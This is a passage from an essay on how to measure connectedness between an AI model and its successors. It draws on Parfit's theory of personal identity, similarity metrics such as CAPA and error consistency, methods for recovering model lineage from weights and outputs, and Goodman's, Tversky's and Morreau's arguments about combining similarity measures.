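Retention suits connectedness better than overlap does, because a new ability does not break an old connection. Suppose a successor keeps all of the old model's abilities, but they make up only 1% of what it can do. The two models may not be similar, but Parfit counts the connections that hold, and here all of them do. If the additions also changed how the successor behaves, a test of its dispositions should detect the loss. Retention also gives a sensible answer for a model that merges two fine-tunes. The merged model may keep nearly all the abilities of both, and it would then count as closely connected to each parent, which Parfit's account permits.

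### Agreement in mistakes

The kappa of 0.21 in the example is also the pair's error consistency, which is kappa applied to whether each answer is right or wrong. Geirhos and colleagues proposed error consistency in 2020 to compare image classifiers with people. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found two faults in the measure.

Error consistency counts two wrong answers as agreement even when they differ. In the example, both models are wrong on 10 questions, and error consistency is 0.21 whether they chose the same wrong option on all ten or on none. It also does not use the probabilities the models give to each option. If one model gives the two options of a question 0.49 and 0.51 and the other gives them 0.51 and 0.49, this counts as full disagreement, although the probabilities are almost the same. If one gives 0.99 and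 0.01 and the other 0.51 and 0.49, this counts as agreement.

Goel and colleagues designed Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, or CAPA, to mend both faults. It has the same form as kappa:

CAPA = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the chance that the two models would choose the same option if each drew its answer from its own probabilities. For each question, one multiplies the two models' probabilities for every option and adds the products, then averages over the questions. The other term is the agreement expected from unrelated models:

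c_exp = p̄_A p̄_B + (1 − p̄_A)(1 − p̄_B) / (n − 1)

where p̄ is the average probability that a model gives to the right option and n is the number of options. The division by n − 1 assumes that unrelated models spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong options.

Suppose the 100 questions have four options each, and each model puts all its probability on one option per question. Then c_exp is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 / 3 = 0.58. If the models chose the same wrong option on 4 questions, they gave the same answer to 64, and CAPA is (0.64 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.14.

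CAPA seems to capture a real similarity between models. Goel and colleagues had nine language models judge other models' written answers without showing them the correct answers. All nine gave higher marks to models that were more similar to them by CAPA, even after the researchers controlled for those models' accuracy.

CAPA is awkward as a measure of connectedness because a model compared with an exact copy of itself scores below 1 unless it is completely certain of every answer. If a model gives the right option a probability of 0.8 on every two-way question, its observed agreement with its copy is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The expected agreement is also 0.68, so CAPA is zero. An unrelated model that happens to be equally confident would get the same score as the copy. Using only each model's preferred option removes the problem but also discards the probabilities that CAPA was meant to include.

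Tieman and Markou object that CAPA counts agreement on right answers, whereas they want to know whether two models fail together. They take the cases where at least one model is wrong and measure the share in which both models give the same wrong answer. They sample five answers per question from each model and compare every answer from one with every answer from the other, which preserves differences that a single answer would hide.

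With one answer per question, the example has 40 questions that at least one model gets wrong. The table shows how the 10 that both get wrong affect the three measures.

| Same wrong option chosen on | Error consistency | CAPA | Shared wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 questions | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 4 of 10 questions | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| 10 of 10 questions | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.25 |

Tieman and Markou also correct their measure for chance more realistically than CAPA does. Many questions have one tempting wrong option, so even unrelated models often make the same mistake. For each pair among their 38 models, they estimate from the other 36 how often two wrong answers to the same question match. On the eight of their ten benchmarks that had fixed options, the rank correlation between CAPA and their measure was between 0.87 and 0.98, with each measure using its own correction for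 chance. So the two measures rank pairs of models similarly, although they count different things.

Shared wrong answers alone can't measure connectedness. A successor that kept every right answer and corrected every mistake would score zero, as if it were unconnected to its predecessor.

### Abilities as psychological features

Parfit's later list of connections is broad enough to include an ability that carries over from one model to the next. But some abilities seem to matter more than others. Two strangers are not connected just because both can add two numbers, which nearly every adult can do. A pianist who could no longer play would probably feel that she had lost an important part of herself. A benchmark gives each question the same weight, so losing an obscure fact about chemistry lowers retention as much as losing a skill the model uses every day.

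Measures of ability also leave out false beliefs. If a person has believed for twenty years that bats are blind, that belief connects her to her earlier self as much as a true one would. On this view, a new model loses a connection to the old one whenever it corrects an error, as the new model in the example did on 20 questions. If it also repeats 4 of the old model's wrong answers, the two models give the same answer to 64 of the 100 questions. The new model has then kept 86% of the old model's right answers but at most 64% of its beliefs.

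Whether a wrong answer expresses a belief depends on how firmly the model holds it. A guess that changes from one version to the next does not connect the two versions psychologically. If the old model gives a wrong option a probability of 0.95 however the question is phrased, its answer is much more like a conviction. A fair count of retained beliefs would therefore weight right and wrong answers alike by confidence, as described above.

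As models improve, their wrong answers become more useful for detecting a connection between them, because strong models converge on the right answers. Two models that each answer 95% of the questions correctly must both be right on at least 90%, so their overlap is at least 0.90 even if different companies trained them on different data. Two models that each answer 50% correctly could have no overlap. A question usually has one right answer and many wrong ones, so an unusual mistake that two models share is better evidence of a connection than many shared correct answers.

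Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each one with models from other developers in the same group. On two broad benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard, the more accurate models had higher CAPA, a measure of how much more similar models' mistakes are than their accuracy would explain. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, and a different architecture did not seem to be enough to prevent it.

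## Telling inherited similarity from coincidence

Connectedness in Parfit's sense requires the later state to depend on the earlier one, so similarity alone is not enough. Suppose a stranger has, by chance, apparent memories of a week in Lisbon that match yours in every detail. She doesn't remember your week, because it had no part in producing her memories. For the same reason, two models can agree on every question, mistakes included, without being connected.

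### What kind of cause

Parfit set out three versions of this requirement. On the narrow version, the dependence must have its normal cause, which for a memory is the trace that an experience leaves in the person's own brain. On the wide version any reliable cause will do, and on the widest version any cause at all. The choice of version matters for Parfit's teletransporter, which scans a traveler's body, destroys it and builds an exact replica on Mars. The replica's memories depend on the traveler's experiences only through a scan and a radio signal, so they fail the narrow version. Parfit thought that any cause was good enough. He argued that a complete cure from a treatment that usually fails is as good as one from a treatment that always works.

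It is unclear what would count as the normal cause of psychological connectedness between models. Developers usually make a successor by copying a file of weights and training the copy further, which is more like teletransportation than growing older. They also often use distillation, in which a new network is trained to imitate an older one's outputs. Both methods are normal if the word means whatever developers usually do, but only the first is if it means that the same weights carry on.

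The widest version has the opposite problem of allowing very weak links. Language models now write some of the text on the web, and developers train new models on web text. A new model may pick up a turn of phrase from an unrelated company's model, and under the widest version that phrase could count as a connection between the two.

In *Is Psychology What Matters in Survival?*, Gustafsson argues that some restriction on the cause of psychological connections is unavoidable. Gustafsson is arguing against the purely psychological view, on which special concern for a future person depends only on psychological connections and their causal relations, with no need for a continuing brain. The argument uses Parfit's case of a sleeping pill that lets you stay awake for an hour but leaves you with no memory of the second half hour. If the connections are memories and the chain of them must run forward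 in time, nothing links you in that second half hour to the person who wakes up. It should then make no difference to you whether you took this pill or a fatal poison, which Gustafsson finds implausible.

One way out is to let the chain run backward as well. You remember the time before the pill, and so will the person who wakes up, so a chain can go back to that time and then forward to the morning. But the same kind of chain links the two people in another of Parfit's cases, in which surgeons divide a brain and put each half into a new body. Gustafsson calls them Lefty and Righty. Both are connected to the original person, so if chains may run backward, Lefty has reason for special concern about Righty, who is someone else living at the same time. The two cases have the same pattern of connections, so a rule based only on that pattern must either deny you special concern for the person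 who wakes up or give Lefty special concern for Righty. Gustafsson concludes that psychological continuity can't be what matters unless a continuing brain causes the connections.

One reply is that beliefs and desires also last through the night, so a forward chain exists even without memories. Gustafsson answers that causal links between mental states can be trivial in ways that don't seem to matter, and that ruling those links out already means restricting which kinds of cause count.

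Developers create the same pattern whenever they abandon a version. Suppose a company trains a model for another week, dislikes the result, and builds its next release from the copy it saved before that week. The abandoned version is related to the release as you during the lost half hour are related to the person who wakes up, and also as Lefty is related to Righty. For people, a continuing brain distinguishes these two cases. Models have no equivalent, because every version is a file copied from an earlier file. The abandoned version is therefore best described as a sibling of the release, and however similar they are, neither inherited anything from the other. A test of connectedness has to distinguish a model's ancestors from its siblings, as well as related models from unrelated ones.

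### Why a similarity score is not enough

A similarity score is computed from two models as they are now. If an exact copy of a model and an independently trained one gave the same outputs, every score based on outputs would be the same for both, although only the copy came from the original. The score can still be evidence of descent, and Bayes' rule gives its strength:

odds of descent after the score = odds before × P(score | descendant) / P(score | unrelated)

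Suppose half of the candidates are descendants, so the odds of descent start at 1. If 90% of descendants and 60% of unrelated models score above 0.95, a score in that range raises the odds only to 1.5, a probability of 60%. If just 1% of unrelated models score that high, the odds rise to 90, a probability of about 99%.

Separately trained models learn the same facts and much the same representations, so those features are poor evidence of descent even though they make up much of a model's psychology. The best evidence comes from features that unrelated models almost never share, such as unusual mistakes, the exact arrangement of the weights, or a favorite "random" number. Paternity tests similarly compare stretches of DNA that vary a great deal between people and mostly have no visible effect. A lineage test can therefore be very accurate without showing how much of a model's knowledge or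 character came from its ancestor.

### Recovering lineage from weights

*Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen, 2024) reports that more than 60% of the models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, have no information about their origin. The paper tries to reconstruct the missing family trees from the weights alone. For each pair of models, it computes the Euclidean distance between the weights, averaged over the layers. In a tree of 21 models over three generations, this distance correlated at 0.99 with the number of fine-tuning steps between the two models.

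Geometry helps explain why this works. If every fine-tune moved the weights one unit in an unrelated direction, a parent and child would be 1 apart, two siblings 1.41 and two cousins 2, so joining the closest pairs would reproduce the tree. Horwitz and colleagues tested a hard case, three siblings whose fine-tuning differed only in the random seed, and each was still closer to the parent than to its siblings. For models fine-tuned with low-rank adapters, they used the rank of the weight difference instead of the distance, since the difference between adapters of rank 8 and rank 16 has rank at most 24.

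Distance is symmetric, so it can't show which of two models came first. For the direction, Horwitz and colleagues used kurtosis, a measure of how many extreme values a set of numbers has:

k = E[(w − μ)⁴] / (E[(w − μ)²])²

where w is a weight in a layer and μ is the layer's mean. They found that kurtosis rises almost steadily while a network trains on broad data and falls almost steadily during specialized fine-tuning. Among fine-tuned models, the one with the higher kurtosis is therefore probably the ancestor. An algorithm then picks the directed tree that best fits both the distances and the directions.

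They tested this on collections of 105 image models, each made up of five family trees. A link counted as correct only if its position and direction were both right, and guessing would have been right about 5% of the time. Accuracy was 100% for adapters of varying rank, 96% for adapters of equal rank, 94% for full fine-tuning and 83% for a mixture of methods. On five released versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, the method got every link right except one, labeling version 1.4 a child of version 1.3 instead of a sibling. The method requires knowing in advance whether each model had broad or specialized training, and it does not handle models made by merging two parents.

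Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, compared seven methods on models whose ancestry they knew because they had trained them. Their own method uses the skip connections in modern networks, where each block adds its result to its input instead of replacing it. For each block they multiply the matrix that writes the result by the matrix that reads the input:

M = W_out W_in

Reordering or rescaling the neurons inside the block changes both matrices, but the changes cancel in the product. Training also gives M a strong component along the identity matrix in every network, related or not, so they subtract it:

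R = M − (tr(M)/d) I

where tr(M) is the sum of the diagonal entries and d is the width of the network. The lineage score is the cosine similarity between the two models' versions of R, averaged over matched blocks.

A block of width 2 shows what the subtraction does. Suppose one model has M with rows (−3, 1) and (0, −1), and an unrelated model has rows (−2, 0) and (1, −2). The cosine between these matrices is 0.80, which suggests that the models are related. Both diagonals average −2. Subtracting −2 from each diagonal entry leaves rows (−1, 1) and (0, 1) for the first model and (0, 0) and (1, 0) for the second, and the cosine falls to 0.

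The comparison used 52 pairs of small networks and 45 pairs of language models. The language models had about 30 million weights each, were built like GPT-2, and were trained on simple children's stories. In some pairs, one model was a descendant of the other, made by fine-tuning, pruning (removing the smallest weights) or quantizing it, or, for some of the small networks, by adding random noise to its weights. The models in each remaining pair shared no weights. The table gives each method's AUROC, which here is the probability that a descendant scores higher than an unrelated model.

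| Method | What it compares | Small networks | Small language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thakur and Khoury's score | Weights | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Cosine of the weights | Weights | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Euclidean distance after matching blocks | Weights | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Distance between singular values | Weights | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| SVCCA (CCA on the main directions) | Activations | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| CKA | Activations | 0.83 | 0.86 |
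| IPGuard (answers on borderline inputs) | Decisions | 0.70 | 0.91 |

The plain cosine of the weights does as well here as Thakur and Khoury's new score, which does better only when someone disguises a model. Thakur and Khoury reordered and rescaled neurons without changing what the networks computed. Strong rescaling of the small networks lowered the AUROC of the Euclidean distance to 0, meaning that every descendant ranked below every unrelated model, but did not change the new score. In released language models with 7 to 8 billion weights, reordering the neurons lowered the cosine between each base model and its fine-tuned version by 0.93 to 0.99, to almost zero.

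About one time in six or seven, CKA ranked an unrelated model as more similar than a descendant, so even the standard measure of representational similarity doesn't reliably identify ancestry. SVCCA did much better, but the networks were tiny, and all the test pairs in the last column came from only three independently trained language models.

Thakur and Khoury also scored ten released models against Llama 2 7B. The chat version scored 0.995 and Vicuna, a fine-tune by another group, scored 0.996. CodeLlama, which had extensive further training on computer code, scored 0.336. The other seven had the same architecture but were trained separately, and none scored above 0.0004. The method requires the weights of both models, which must have the same number of layers and the same width. Because the score is symmetric, it doesn't show which model is the parent.

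### Recovering lineage from outputs

*LLM DNA* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for models whose weights are private. Each model answers 600 prompts, 100 from each of six public benchmarks. An encoder turns each answer into an embedding, and the 600 embeddings are joined into one long vector. Multiplying this vector by a fixed random matrix reduces it to 128 numbers, the model's "DNA". Such random projections roughly preserve distances, so the Euclidean distance between two models' DNA approximates the distance between their embedded answers.

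Wu and colleagues computed DNA for 305 models from 153 organizations. They took 83 pairs that Hugging Face documents as related and 83 random pairs, which they treated as unrelated, and trained a classifier on 80% of these pairs. On the remaining pairs, its AUROC was 0.98 to 0.99, depending on the encoder. Guessing that two models are related whenever the same organization released them gave an AUROC of 0.61. The method worked equally well when the prompts were strings of random words.

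Random pairs are an easy comparison because most of them join models with little in common. When Wu and colleagues kept only models that use the same Qwen tokenizer, which resemble one another more, the AUROC fell to between 0.93 and 0.96. The classifier also made some errors that look like coincidence, such as linking Falcon-7B-Instruct with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, and a small Qwen3 derivative with OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. Wu and colleagues attribute many such errors to gaps in the documentation. This explanation is plausible for pairs within the Qwen family, which make up most of their examples, but much less plausible for models from different companies.

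The theory behind LLM DNA has the same weakness. Wu and colleagues prove in an "inheritance" theorem that a model's descendants have DNA similar to its own. But they define evolution as any operation that changes a model's behavior by less than some threshold, so an unrelated model that happened to behave almost identically would count as evolved from the first. They have shown that similar behavior gives similar DNA, which is useful, but their definition leaves out the causal requirement.

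*One Token Is Enough* uses the kind of trivial feature that makes good evidence of inheritance. It reports the one-word answers that 165 models gave to ten requests, such as naming a random number, color or city, in four languages. Models are bad at choosing randomly, and their biases differ. Asked in English for a number from 1 to 100, Qwen3-Max said 42 in all 30 trials, while Claude Sonnet 5 mostly said 47 and Llama 3.3 mostly said 53. The average JS divergence was typically 0.14 bits between two halves of one model's answers and 0.46 bits between different models' answers, out of a maximum of 1.

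For 59.5% of the models, the nearest other model belonged to the same family, compared with 18.4% expected by chance. This family resemblance appeared mainly between nearest neighbors, and sorting all the models into 19 clusters hardly reproduced the families. Further training can also erase the resemblance. Nvidia's Nemotron Super 49B is a documented derivative of Llama 3.3, but its answers were closer to those of Qwen models than to those of any Llama model. Palmyra X5, which its vendor markets as its own model, was as close to an open Qwen model as a model typically is to itself, which is strong evidence of a relationship but not proof. For closed models, a family match is weaker evidence of inheritance, because companies seldom disclose whether a release continues the old weights or starts from new ones.

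Neither of these methods can tell a parent from a child. Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, recover the direction without seeing the weights, though they need the probabilities a model gives to a supplied text. Fine-tuning on a set of examples makes a model give those examples a higher probability, and the model's children inherit some of this increase. For a task τ, a candidate parent f and a model m, they compute

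δ_τ(f → m) = average over the examples of (log probability per token under m − log probability per token under f)

If f really is the parent, only the task used to make m should show a large increase, and the other tasks should barely change. If f is a grandparent, two tasks should show an increase. If f is on another branch, m should do worse on whatever f learned there. Ogawa and colleagues turn this into a score,

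s(f → m) = δ₁ − max(δ₂, |δ_min|)

where δ₁ and δ₂ are the largest and second-largest changes and δ_min is the lowest.

Suppose a developer fine-tunes one copy of a base model on math and another on summarization, then fine-tunes the math model on translation. The table gives made-up changes in fit for the translation model, measured against each possible parent.

| Candidate parent | Math | Translation | Summarization | Score |
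|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | +0.4 | +0.6 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Math model | −0.1 | +0.6 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Summarization model | +0.4 | +0.6 | −0.5 | 0.1 |

The math model correctly gets the highest score. If we swap the roles and test the translation model as the math model's parent, the score is −0.5. The TRACE-Edge algorithm then finds the tree with the highest total score. A simpler version, TRACE-Set, lists the tasks in each model's history and looks for a parent whose list is one task shorter.

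Ogawa and colleagues built 25 trees of seven or nine models and counted how often each method found the right parent.

| Method | Tested on the training examples | Tested on new examples of the same tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Calling every model a child of the base | 32% | 32% |
| Linking models whose outputs agree most | 62% | 51% |
| TRACE-Edge | 74% | 56% |
| TRACE-Set | 84% | 50% |

The drop in the last column shows what the child inherits. With the original training examples, the sign of the change correctly identified an ancestor's task in 22 of 24 cases. With new examples of the same tasks, it was right 46% of the time, no better than chance. The child's detectable inheritance is therefore mostly the parent's familiarity with particular texts, with little of its general skill at the task. This familiarity is closer to Locke's memory of particular experiences than anything else researchers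 measure in models, though fitting a text better is very different from remembering an event.

The method assumes that the base model, the full list of tasks and every model in the tree are known, and it can't handle merged models. A model from outside the tree that was trained on the same examples would show the same familiarity with them without having inherited it. The method excludes this case by assuming that every model belongs to one tree. When Ogawa and colleagues used the weights instead, linking the models by distance recovered every connection in every tree, but not which model in each pair was the parent.

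### Whether descent comes in degrees

We can count descent in steps, like generations in a family tree, but a step is whatever a developer chose to save and release. Each Stable Diffusion version continued an earlier one, and the developers could have released more or fewer. Llama 2 Chat and CodeLlama are each one documented step from Llama 2, yet they scored 0.995 and 0.336. The 0.99 correlation between steps and distance held in a tree where the researchers had made all the steps broadly similar.

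The amount of training since the split is a better candidate, and the 0.336 for CodeLlama probably reflects it. But the amount of training is a poor guide to psychological change. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct on math problems and found that its DNA had moved by 0.69 after ten examples and by only 0.80 after 10,000. Some of the first 0.69 may be ordinary variation between two runs of the same model. Even a short fine-tune on insecure code altered GPT-4o's character.

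Descent can also be partial. Thakur and Khoury copied 0, 4, 8, 12 or all 16 blocks of one small network into an unrelated one. In another test, they averaged two unrelated networks in different proportions. Their lineage score rose with the share that came from the first network, with a rank correlation of 0.96 in both tests. So a model can be a quarter or half descended from another in a definite sense. But half the blocks need not hold half of what a network has learned, and averaging two unrelated networks may damage the abilities of both.

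A distilled student and a model retrained on the same data show how far these tests are from Parfit's requirement. The student learned from the teacher's outputs, so on the wide and widest versions it can inherit beliefs and dispositions without inheriting weights. The retrained model learned nothing from the original, so the two are unconnected on all three versions, however alike their shared data makes them. Thakur and Khoury's score was about 0.002 for students and 0.003 for separately trained models, so it barely distinguishes them, which fits only a narrow version that requires the same weights to continue. LLM DNA counts distillation as a form of evolution, but a retrained model that behaved the same way would pass its test too. Thakur and Khoury also compared behavior, and students chose the same most likely token as their teachers 79% of the time. That was only 1.4 points more often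 than separately trained models did, so nearly all of the agreement came from the shared data.

Of these measures, the share of the ancestor's features that survive is closest to what Parfit meant by degree of connectedness. Correcting this share for chance, as kappa does, gives useful evidence of descent but a bad measure of connectedness. A woman's belief that seven eights are fifty-six connects her to the schoolgirl she was when she learned it, even though almost every adult believes the same. Likewise, a fine-tuned model inherits both common and rare knowledge from its ancestor. If we already know that it descends from the old model, we have no reason to discount surviving features because unrelated models also have them.

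A feature that was lost and relearned is not a connection, even in a known descendant. A developer who saved intermediate versions can check for this by testing each one. If every version gives the same answer, the answer very probably carried over. If the answer disappeared for half the training run and then returned, the successor may well have relearned it.

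## Combining the measures into one number

Comparing models by their weights, representations, outputs, dispositions or abilities gives different estimates of how much of an old model is left in its successor, even in cases where the right answer seems obvious. A single figure for connectedness would have to combine these estimates.

### Six cases

The table compares an old model with six others. Entries marked M follow from the mathematics, those marked D rest on published measurements (often of small models), and those marked E are expectations based on related evidence.

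| Model compared with the old one | Weight distance | Similarity of representations | Divergence of outputs | Change in dispositions | Right answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy with its neurons reordered | Large (M) | Perfect (M) | Zero (M) | None (M) | All (M) |
| Quantized copy | About 12% of the old length (M) | Near perfect (E) | Small (E) | Little (E) | Nearly all (E) |
| Light harmful fine-tune | Small (D) | High (E) | Small on most prompts (E) | Large (D) | Most (E) |
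| Long continuation of training | Medium to large (D) | Lower (E) | Medium (E) | Unpredictable (E) | About three-quarters on a hard exam (D) |
| Retrained on the same data from a new random start | Large, even after alignment (D) | High (D) | Medium (D) | Little (E) | Most (E) |
| Unrelated model | Undefined if the architectures differ (M) | Often high (D) | Large (D) | Varies by company (D) | High if both models score high (M) |

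The figure for the quantized copy is the earlier estimate for rounding to 16 values. The distance for continued training is based on CodeLlama's low score on Thakur and Khoury's lineage test. The three-quarters figure comes from the updates that Sheng and Lu tested and is only a rough stand-in, because some of those successors may not have continued the old weights. The last entry follows from arithmetic, since two models that each get nearly every question right must share most of their right answers.

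On Parfit's account, the first two models are almost completely connected to the old one. The harmful fine-tune has kept most of the old model's knowledge and lost part of its character. Continued training preserves some connections and breaks others. The retrained and unrelated models have no connections to the old model, because nothing in it caused anything in them. No column of the table gives this order. Weight distance groups the reordered copy with the retrained and unrelated models, and the other columns can place those models close to the copy.

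Averaging the columns can give the harmful fine-tune, whose character is damaged, a higher similarity to the original than the reordered copy, which behaves identically to the original. Suppose each column gives a similarity from 0 to 1. The reordered copy might get 0 for its weights and 1 for the other four columns, averaging 0.80. The harmful fine-tune might get 0.4 for dispositions and 0.95 for the other four, averaging 0.84.

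It makes more sense to use the measures for different purposes. Weights are good evidence of descent, and descent works better as a condition for connectedness than as a term in a sum. A model that inherited nothing from the old one, by any kind of cause one accepts, has a connectedness of zero, however similar it is. For a descendant, the number should measure how much it has kept of the old model's dispositions, knowledge and skills. Representations and outputs are evidence about those features, especially in untested situations, so counting them separately would count the same features twice.

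### Benchmarks that compare the measures

For representations to serve as evidence about behavior, models with more similar representations should also behave more similarly. *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) tested 24 measures of representational similarity on networks that process text, images or graphs (data made of linked points, such as a social network).

In two of their six tests, the researchers used the networks' outputs as the standard for judging the measures. They trained ten networks that differed only in their random seeds, which gives 45 pairs, and checked whether pairs with less similar representations also had less similar outputs or accuracy. In three other tests, they trained groups of networks differently and checked whether each measure gave higher similarity scores to networks from the same group. For example, one group was trained on data containing a shortcut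 that revealed the right answer, while another group was trained on data where the shortcut was random. In the last test, they checked whether layers further apart in a network got lower similarity scores.

The table shows the rank correlation between representational similarity and the JS divergence of the outputs, for one architecture and dataset of each type. A value of 1 would mean that the measure ranks the pairs of models by similarity exactly as the JS divergence does, and a negative value means that it tends to reverse that order.

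| Measure | Graphs | Text | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| A weighted form of CCA | 0.38 | −0.32 | 0.13 |
| Linear regression | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Procrustes, after scaling to equal size | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Procrustes, without scaling | −0.18 | 0.49 | 0.10 |
| Shared nearest neighbors | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.36 |

The two Procrustes measures differ only in whether they scale the activation tables first, yet on graphs one correlates at 0.63 and the other at −0.18. Linear regression, which suits connectedness better in principle, barely tracks the text models' outputs. Across all the tests, CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. No measure did best everywhere, and Klabunde and Wald's team advises choosing one to suit the task.

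The correlations could be higher for a developer's successive releases, because networks that differ only in their random seeds may be too alike for any measure to rank reliably. The benchmark also covers only classifiers and the last hidden layer. *From Layers to Networks* (2026) uses ReSi and a second benchmark to test measures that compare whole networks instead of single layers. It also describes the performance of similarity measures as very dependent on the task.

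Very high similarity may be more informative than moderate similarity. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) scores how well each of two representations can be turned into the other using a limited set of transformations, such as rotations. As this score approached 1, so did the probability that the networks had nearly equal accuracy. Networks with low scores often had nearly equal accuracy too. However, accuracy is a crude standard, because two models with equal accuracy can be right about different questions.

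### Two successors

Even with perfect measurements of what each successor has kept, someone would have to decide how much each kind of feature counts. Suppose successor A keeps 0.9 of the old model's values and 0.5 of its skills, while B keeps 0.6 of the values and 0.9 of the skills. Which one gets the higher total depends on how much values count relative to skills. This section calls the share that each score contributes to the total its importance, to avoid confusion with a network's weights.

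| | Values kept | Skills kept | Total at equal importance | Total with values at 0.7 and skills at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successor A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Successor B | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.69 |

B is closer to the old model if values and skills count equally, and A is closer if values count for 0.7. If w is the importance of values, the totals are

A: 0.9w + 0.5(1 − w)

B: 0.6w + 0.9(1 − w)

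They are equal when w = 4/7, or about 0.57. Above that, A is closer.

The effect of giving the scores equal importance depends on how each one is scaled. Suppose the test of values consists of yes-or-no questions. A successor that had lost all its values and answered at random would still match half of the old answers, so there is a case for treating 0.5 as zero. A's score for values then becomes (0.9 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.8, and B's becomes 0.2. At equal importance, A's total is 0.65 and B's is 0.55, which reverses their order even though the models and the importances are the same.

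The same problem arises within a single kind of connection, because Parfit defines connectedness by both "strength and number". Suppose the old model held 1,000 beliefs with full confidence. One successor keeps 900 of them at half the confidence, and another keeps 500 at full confidence. If we add up the confidence, the second is more connected to the old model, by 500 to 450. If we add up the square roots of the confidence, which gives weak beliefs more credit, the first is more connected, by about 636 to 500. Parfit's account gives no reason to choose one sum over the other.

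### Goodman's objection

The philosopher Nelson Goodman held that calling two things similar means little until one says in what respect. In *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972), he argued that counting shared properties cannot measure how alike things are if a property is just the set of things that have it. In a universe of n things, a set that contains both a and b may or may not contain each of the other n − 2 things, so every pair shares 2ⁿ⁻² properties. By this count, two versions of a model are no more alike than a model and an unrelated object.

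Goodman argued that counting only the important properties would not solve the problem, because importance varies with the person and the occasion. At an airport, a bystander may notice the color and shape of the bags, while the pilot cares about their weight and the passengers care about who owns them and where they are going. Each would group the bags differently. Similarly, a programmer might find two versions of a model nearly interchangeable, while someone who had confided in the old version every evening might hardly recognize the new one.

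Goodman also thought that naming the respect in which two things are similar makes the word "similar" unnecessary. To say that two models are similar in that both refuse to help with burglaries is only to say that both refuse. If he is right, a total adds no facts to a list of what a successor has kept.

Measures of representations have a similar problem. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), a rise in one similarity score does not show that two representations have become more alike in every aspect of their geometry. Interpreting the rise requires knowing which relations between inputs the score compares.

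The usual reply is that similarity can be precise once a context fixes the respects and their importance. The psychologist Amos Tversky gave a formula for this in 1977. He treated each thing as a set of features and compared the features two things share with those that only one of them has:

similarity = f(shared) / [ f(shared) + α f(only in the first) + β f(only in the second) ]

Here f gives the combined importance of a set of features, and α and β set how much the distinctive features of each item count. Unlike a metric, the formula need not be symmetric. This fits Tversky's experiments, in which people rated North Korea as more similar to China than China was to North Korea.

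The formula includes two measures of ability as special cases. In the earlier example of 100 questions, both models answered 60 correctly, the old model alone answered another 10, and the new model alone answered another 20. If every answer is equally important, setting α = β = 1 gives the overlap, 60 / 90 = 0.67, and setting α = 1 and β = 0 gives the retention rate, 60 / 70 = 0.86. Connectedness requires the second setting, because it ignores whatever the new model has added. We still have to choose f, which contains all the judgments of importance that Goodman distrusted.

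### Morreau's theorem

Goodman said that importance is unstable. Morreau (2010), in *It Simply Does Not Add Up*, makes the stronger claim that no acceptable rule can combine similarities in several respects into an overall ranking. He first considers two simple rules. Under one, a successor is closer only if it is at least as close in every respect, but then neither A nor B would be closer to the old model. Under the other, the respects are ranked by priority and the lower ones only break ties, but then, if values ranked first, a tiny advantage in values would outweigh the loss of every skill.

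A third rule favors whichever successor is closer in most respects. Three successors are enough to break it.

| | Knowledge kept | Values kept | Skills kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successor C | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Successor D | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Successor E | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

C beats D on knowledge and skills, D beats E on knowledge and values, and E beats C on values and skills. Ranking them by who wins on most measures therefore produces a cycle, as majority voting sometimes does.

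Morreau then adapts a famous result about voting that the economist Kenneth Arrow proved around 1950, with respects in place of voters and successors in place of candidates. He asks for a rule that meets three conditions:

- It ranks the successors consistently, without circles, for every combination of rankings in the separate respects.
- A successor that is at least as close as another in every respect is at least as close overall.
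- The overall order of two successors depends only on how those two compare in each respect.

If there are at least three successors, any such rule makes one respect a "dictator". Whenever one successor is closer than another in that respect, the rule ranks it at least as close overall, however the two compare in other respects.

Leaving ties aside, the proof starts with a successor Z that comes last in every respect, and therefore last overall. We then move Z from last place to first in one respect after another, until it is first in all of them and therefore first overall.

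Z can never be in the middle of the overall ranking along the way. Suppose it were, with X ahead of Z and Z ahead of Y. Because Z is first or last in every respect, we can put Y ahead of X in all of them without changing how either compares with Z. By the third condition, X is still ahead of Z overall, and Z ahead of Y, so X is ahead of Y. But Y is now closer than X in every respect, which contradicts the second condition. Z must therefore jump from last to first overall when we move it in one particular respect.

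That respect is the dictator. Whenever one successor, X, is ahead of another, Y, in that respect, we can place a third successor, Z, between them in it, first in the respects we moved earlier and last in the rest. Z then compares with X as it did just before the jump, so X is ahead of Z overall. Z compares with Y as it did just after the jump, so Z is ahead of Y overall. X is therefore ahead of Y overall, and by the third condition this would hold even if Z did not exist.

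Parfit's causal requirement already makes descent a dictator in Morreau's sense. If models that don't descend from the original always score zero, a descendant is at least as connected to the original as a non-descendant, however the two compare on the other measures. This seems right, but it doesn't solve the problem of combining the measures, because Morreau's argument applies again to the ranking of the descendants.

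### Replies to Morreau

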